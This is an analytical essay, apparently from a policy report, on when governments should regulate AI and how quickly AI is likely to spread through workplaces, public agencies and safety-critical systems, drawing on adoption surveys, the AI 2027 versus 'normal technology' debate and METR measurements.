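The AI safety institutes in London and Washington opened within a year of ChatGPT's release. The EU proposed its AI law before ChatGPT existed, but the early draft had no good category for general-purpose models, which soon became the most important kind of AI. Acting early therefore did not mean that lawmakers understood the technology. By contrast, Britain's testers understood a fault in GPT-5.5 but had no legal power to act on it.

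The pacing problem is real for detailed technical rules that many parties must agree on. When the Commission requested its standards, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-4. By the time the first standard appeared, GPT-5.6 had been on general release for months. Government expertise need not lag in the same way, because a single minister or president can hire experts or order a test within months.

### Waiting or acting early

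One argument for waiting is that bad laws are hard to undo. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that legislators should start by requiring transparency and use what they learn to write stricter rules, since overly prescriptive laws can become "safety theater". The EU's experience partly supports this. Governments can also abuse powers they are given early. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government that can block a model could demand other concessions from its maker, including limits on speech.

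The case for acting early is that there may not be time to pass light rules first and stricter ones later. Transformer objected that Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, while California had passed SB 53, a fairly light law, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. If stricter rules took as long again, the two steps would take more than five and a half years. That comparison exaggerates how slow legislatures are, because SB 53 passed in the year it was introduced, and most of the delay came before anyone had drafted it. But a legislature that waits for a disaster may write its law in a hurry.

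The dispute is partly about which action to take early. Testers, incident reports and access to internal models provide the evidence that legislators who prefer to wait say they are waiting for, and a government can scale these measures back if the danger turns out to be small. Detailed technical requirements are riskier to write early because they depend on guesses about how AI will develop. LawAI promotes an essay on "radical optionality", which calls for far-reaching efforts to keep governments' options open in case AI transforms society. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a mandatory system would need a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, and that the June order starts to build one.

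## Whether past delays predict the pace of AI

Governments have plenty of time to write careful rules if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, but very little if it spreads as fast as telehealth did in 2020. Many people expect AI to spread slowly because ministries and critical industries have often been slow to adopt new technology. How well those delays predict the pace of AI depends on what caused them and whether the same causes apply to AI.

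### The argument from history

The best-known version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to take decades. They present this as a worldview and do not set out a formal proof, but the case for slow change rests on roughly five premises:

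1. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change the economy.
2. The main causes of delay were organisational, such as the need to redesign factories and retrain workers.
3. The same causes apply to AI.
4. AI will not remove those causes, however capable it becomes.
5. No crisis or rivalry will make organisations override them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the first three directly. They also say their reasoning holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", which amounts to the fourth. They defend the fifth only in part. They think regulators can stop companies from racing to cut corners on safety, but leave military AI out of their analysis.

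They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier collected about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as who will commit a crime, and most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Epic's sepsis model illustrates the danger of complex models. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. This made the model look accurate on old records, but the information was no help on a ward, where the aim was to catch sepsis before a doctor did.

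Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated their position with Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They now put more weight on removing obstacles, for example by asking how to speed up clinical trials if trials delay new medicines more than drug discovery does. They also criticise people who resist driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. This makes their view more useful to a government but less of a forecast, because organisations that can remove a bottleneck need not wait as long as their predecessors did.

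### What caused the earlier delays

History supports the claim that productivity gains take decades, but adoption has only sometimes taken that long. American manufacturers waited about forty years for the big gains from electricity, and electronic tax filing took about 25 years to spread. Electronic hospital records took about eight years once the government paid for them. These times vary so widely that their average is little help in predicting the next case. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on David's study of factories, but David denied that it could predict when a later surge would come.

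The causes of past delays were mostly organisational, but several were not. The table lists the main causes and shows whether each applies to AI.

| Cause of delay | Earlier case | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Work had to be redesigned | Factory motors | Yes, for large gains |
| Users needed costly equipment first | Rural power lines | Hardly at all for chatbots |
| Equipment lasted for decades | Fly-by-wire aircraft | Only if AI is part of the equipment |
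| A regulator had to approve safety | Reactor protection | Yes, for control of machinery |
| Rivals had to agree on one system | Positive train control | Where AI needs shared data |
| Old software was risky to replace | IRS master file | Yes, but AI may do some of the work |

An office chatbot avoids nearly all of these obstacles at first, while an AI system that runs a reactor would face most of them. Past delays therefore support a forecast that AI will take decades to be adopted for running reactors, but they give little reason to expect a similar delay for office chatbots.

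### Individuals moved quickly

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared AI with the personal computer. They copied the wording of a question that the US government had asked about computers in 1984 and put it to thousands of workers in 2024. They report that 25% of workers used a computer in their jobs three years after IBM released its PC, and about 27% used generative AI two years after ChatGPT appeared. Price probably explains much of AI's faster adoption, since a PC was expensive and ChatGPT was free. ChatGPT also required no technical skill, and workers could start using it before their employers had made any decision about it.

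A draft of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that workers adopted AI about as fast as PCs, but the version published in *Management Science* in 2026 found that they adopted AI faster. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which continues the paper's survey, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that PCs took.

Growth has been less steady since then. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the survey found 40.7% of workers using generative AI in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026. In August, the survey found only 40.5%. That low reading may be a quirk of the survey, but nine months without net growth is unusual for a technology in the steep part of its S-curve.

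Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison with PCs ignores both the hours people spend with each technology and the high price of a PC. The high price of PCs explains why AI spread faster but doesn't show that AI spread slowly. The objection about hours is stronger. They cited an estimate that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of American working hours in August 2024. By August 2026 the tracker's figure was 5.3%. That is about 13% of working time for the 40.5% of workers who used AI, or five hours in a 40-hour week. By workers' own estimates, AI saved an average of about 50 minutes a week across all workers, including those who never used it.

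Those savings go mostly to a small share of workers. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 55% of workers did not use AI even once a month. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) suggests why government might lag in adopting AI. The researchers showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did with AI's help. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because fewer than half of workers used AI for most of the tasks they did. Clerical and administrative staff used it less than the content of their work would predict, possibly because of privacy and compliance rules. People with more autonomy used it more than predicted. Government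 offices employ many clerks who handle private records under strict rules, and few of these clerks have much autonomy.

### Organisations have moved slowly

In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies AI at the Wharton business school, describes the same contrast inside companies. Executives keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but their companies as a whole have not. Instead, the teams cause infighting and urgent questions about how to coordinate everyone else. Mollick thinks this is because AI is still a "single-player" technology. If a company gives 10,000 people each a powerful AI, they each use it through a private account and have no better way of working together.

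Mollick's numbers are anecdotes, and the executives may be repeating their teams' boasts. A worker who saves eight hours in a 40-hour week does about 1.2 times as much work, far less than ten times. But few executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen any effect on productivity, which also suggests that whole organisations have gained little so far.

Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI products must learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. Mollick describes a Google study that placed an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. The agent did a lot of useful work, but it also posted a link to a colleague's unfinished draft in answer to a casual question, and contacted senior people about minor problems. In a ministry, sending a draft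 to the wrong person could be a leak. Future agents will probably handle such situations better, and what one agent learns is easy to copy to others. But each agency has its own unwritten rules, and many can't share the records that would reveal them.

If the law requires a person to check every decision for accountability, better models can speed up the work only so far. Suppose a caseworker takes 40 minutes to decide a claim, and so decides 12 in an eight-hour day. If AI prepares each decision and the caseworker needs ten minutes to check it, the daily total rises to 48. It stays at 48 even if the model works instantly and never makes mistakes, because the caseworker still has to check each claim. The agency can raise that total only if legislators accept a different safeguard, such as checking a sample of claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that approving every action greatly reduces the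 benefits of automation, and they prefer audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a deeper version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They compare large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which are also ways of organising relationships between people, and they reject the idea that general AI would give us a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, an agency that adopts AI is adding one complicated social system to another, which is much harder than installing a faster calculator. But they also think nobody can predict the consequences, which counts against confident forecasts of slow change as well as fast change.

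### Can AI replace old software?

Old software has slowed the adoption of new technology at the IRS, Social Security and many banks for decades. If AI can now rewrite that software cheaply, one of the main causes of delay will weaken.

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, according to *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent wrote code, two looked for errors and another fixed them. The translated code passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms. Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 and estimated that three developers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand.

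*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* reports that after the translation, the team ran 11 rounds of security checks and set up continuous automated tests that feed the program unexpected input. The team says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one and runs 2–5% faster in some tests.

The Bun example calls for some caution. Bun (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had bought it the previous December, so the rewrite also advertised its owner's product. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that Bun still had not made a full release by 27 July, more than ten weeks after the new code went into the main version. In 18 days, the number of its bot's proposed code changes still awaiting a decision had almost doubled, to 2,475. The developers also found 19 faults that the tests had missed, which they say they have fixed. Even so, Anthropic was already using the new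 version in its own coding tool. The code had been translated, but the slow part of the work was now reviewing code rather than writing it.

Bun was also much easier to translate than a tax system. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, complains about the quality of Bun's original code in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), but Sumner, who began writing it in 2021, could explain the code and supervise the translation himself. The IRS can't consult the programmers who wrote its system in the 1960s.

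The IRS already compares the old and new programs' results, which would give AI agents an excellent way to check their work. The cost of programming would not be a serious obstacle. Bun's translation cost about 31 cents a line, and at that rate a system of 20 million lines would cost around $6 million. Translating assembly language might cost several times as much, but that would still be far less than the IRS has already spent.

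The time saved depends on how much of the project is programming. If a replacement would take T years, programming makes up a fraction p of that, and AI does the programming s times faster, the new duration is:

new duration = T × (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a ten-year project includes three years of programming, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project would then take 7.3 years. Even instant programming would leave seven years of purchasing, testing, data work and training. If AI also halved those seven years, the total would fall to 3.8 years.

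That is plausible for some of the other work, since AI can also write tests and draft security documents. But the filing season would still come only once a year, and Congress would still have to agree to an earlier budget. The claim that AI won't loosen the old constraints is therefore too strong. It is already reducing delays from writing and checking text or code, though not delays from waiting for people.

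### If AI speeds up its own development

Narayanan and Kapoor's main opponents expect a much larger change. *AI 2027*, a scenario that also appeared in April 2025, describes AI that automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Its defenders argue in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become so capable that lists of its supposed limits will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't overcome them. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

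In November 2025, the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until strong AGI exists, both sides expect AI to spread fairly gradually, as each industry becomes convinced that AI is reliable and builds new routines around it. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology.

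The two sides also agree that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, that governments should hire technical experts, and that companies should be more open about safety. Even the *AI 2027* team therefore accepts the argument from history for the next few years. The team's median estimates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, so the dispute matters most for changes that would take a government a decade.

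In that statement, both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Mollick notes that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A person was involved, but the forecast now looks too cautious.

AI research is also accelerating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how AI affects research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of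 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this speed-up refutes the view that a shortage of computing power would already have stopped AI from accelerating research, though such a shortage could still matter later. The speed-up is weaker evidence about government adoption, because an AI company can use its own model the day it is ready, without a tender or a regulator's approval. Faster research at Anthropic does not shorten a security review at the IRS, but the technology changes more during the review.

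### Crises, rivals and hurried adoption

The premise about crises and rivalry is the weakest of the five. In 2020 the US government removed Medicare's telehealth rules within weeks because of the pandemic. Use of the Pentagon's Maven system doubled in eight months of 2026, during which the United States went to war with Iran. Wars and emergencies clearly can override normal caution. But in both cases most of the equipment already existed and people only had to use it more. Building a new database or training a workforce quickly is much harder, even in a crisis.

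Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars to argue that civilian competition need not make companies reckless. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and lost their driverless businesses. They also list American steamboats among the industries where regulation ended a dangerous race, but that example is less reassuring than they imply because effective boiler rules took 45 years.

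Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, is concerned that a government may wait too long to adopt AI and then rush. Its paper *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the US federal government is behind private companies and will probably fall further behind. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the paper estimates that the Defense Department held 70–90% of federal AI contracts, leaving little for civilian agencies. Scarce specialists, slow purchasing and weak rewards for taking risks will continue to delay government adoption, while companies that use AI well gain money and experience that make further adoption easier.

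Pressure to automate would keep growing during the delay. After a conspicuous failure or a change of priorities, agencies might then deploy AI in a rush, with less time to test it and fewer experts to oversee its suppliers. The systems would also be more capable by then and could do more damage. Forethought therefore recommends steady adoption now, with more technical staff, simpler purchasing and better data. It also suggests preparing teams of experts whom agencies could borrow in an emergency. It acknowledges that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled or the government made adoption a priority, and that careless adoption is also dangerous.

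Later evidence only partly supports the prediction of a widening gap. By late 2025, American public employees were about as likely as private ones to use AI at all, though they still used it less often. Government may be falling behind the few firms that have reorganised around AI while keeping pace with the rest.

Early adoption isn't always safer. Britain electrified its factories later than the United States and avoided some of the American mistakes. Social Security and the IRS computerised early and spent decades stuck with the systems they had built. An agency that rebuilds a service around this year's AI could repeat that mistake, unless it can change models without rebuilding everything else.

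The warning about haste is more convincing. DOGE's contract-reading program made absurd mistakes that a few days of testing would have caught. Telehealth spread even faster, but doctors were better prepared because they already knew how to talk to a patient by telephone. The danger depends on how much preparation a hurried project skips. An agency can reduce it without using AI everywhere by organising its records, keeping a set of old cases for testing and retaining a few people who can judge the results.

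### What an 18-month delay means

Forethought points out that a fixed delay produces a growing gap in capability if AI improves at an increasing rate. METR tracks AI's improvement by measuring each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so any current doubling time is uncertain.

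If an agency's models are L months old and the time horizon doubles every D months, the newest models can handle tasks that are longer by this factor:

ratio = 2^(L/D)

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, slightly faster than in the original results, an 18-month delay contains five doublings and the ratio is 2⁵, or 32. If it doubles every seven months, the same delay contains about 2.6 doublings and the ratio is about six. The table starts from an assumed horizon of 27 hours for the newest models in November 2026 and continues each trend for 18 months.

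| Doubling time | Date | Newest model | 18-month-old model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | November 2026 | 27 hours | 51 minutes | 32 | 26 hours |
| 3.6 months | May 2028 | 864 hours | 27 hours | 32 | 837 hours |
| 7 months | November 2026 | 27 hours | 4.5 hours | 6 | 22 hours |
| 7 months | May 2028 | 160 hours | 27 hours | 6 | 133 hours |

If the doubling time and the agency's delay stay constant, the ratio stays the same, while the difference in hours keeps growing. The ratio rises only if the agency becomes slower or AI progress accelerates. If the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, the ratio would rise from six to 32, even with the agency's delay still at 18 months.

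Whether this matters depends on what the agency does. If its longest routine task takes a person eight hours, then on the faster trend an 18-month-old model could attempt that task within a year, and a newer model would add little after that. But some agencies defend networks, detect fraud or supervise AI companies, and the people or companies they deal with have newer models. These agencies need to keep up, so the ratio matters however good their own models become. They have the strongest case for faster purchasing.

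The calculation also overstates how much delay matters for much of government's work. An AI that succeeds at a task only half the time is not reliable enough for pension decisions, and METR's tasks mostly involve software, where a computer can often check the answer. When METR tried tasks that require judgement, its staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Nobody knows how fast AI is improving at deciding whether a benefits appeal is fair.

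### Estimates for three kinds of use

No single forecast fits all of these uses, so the table gives separate estimates for three of them. The dates depend on the stated assumptions.

| Use | Assumptions | When it reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Office use by American public employees | Growth follows the 2023–2025 curve; between 60% and 100% eventually use AI | 2027–2030 |
| Redesigned services | Agencies must first replace old systems, at the pace of 2019–2025 | 2038–2049 |
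| Redesigned services, with faster replacement | The same, but AI halves the time | 2032–2038 |
| Control built into airliners | First approval in 2035; aircraft last 30 years; every new one has it | About 2062 |

For office use, the 90% mark is the point at which 90% of the people who will eventually use AI at least a few times a year are doing so. Frequent use should take longer. If 60% of public employees eventually use AI several times a week, the 2023–2025 figures imply that 90% of that 60% will be doing so by about 2032. The flat readings in the national tracker are a reason to expect later dates, but better models and free access could make them earlier.

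The estimate for redesigned services uses GAO's count of old federal systems, which implies that agencies modernised 43% of their 2019 list in just under six years. If they kept modernising the same number each year, they would need about 12 years to modernise 90% of a similar list. If progress slowed because the hardest systems came last, and agencies modernised the same fraction of the remaining systems each year, they would need about 23 years.

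An agency can replace its software without improving its service, so the benefits might come even later. Some agencies will be able to start sooner, before replacing their old software, because electronic filing worked well on top of the old master file. Estonia and other countries with shared data should also be faster.

The date for airliners is the most speculative. The Oconee nuclear plant's digital protection system took over a decade to go from approval of its basic platform to planned installation, and European aviation regulators were still consulting on how to assess AI in late 2025. A reasonable guess for first approval is therefore around 2035. Airlines would then need 27 years to replace 90% of their aircraft. If manufacturers could put the AI in a separate box, airlines might install it in about six years, as they did with collision-avoidance systems, and finish in the early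 2040s.

Driverless cars are far ahead of airliners because they can gather evidence quickly. Human driving in the United States results in about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive about 230 million miles without a death for it to be 95% confident that their death rate was lower. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week could cover that distance in just over two years.

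Reactors do not provide this opportunity. If 90 reactors each needed their protection system once a year, it would take more than 3,000 years to collect the 300,000 real cases needed to rule out a very rare fault. Regulators would have to rely on simulation and analysis instead.
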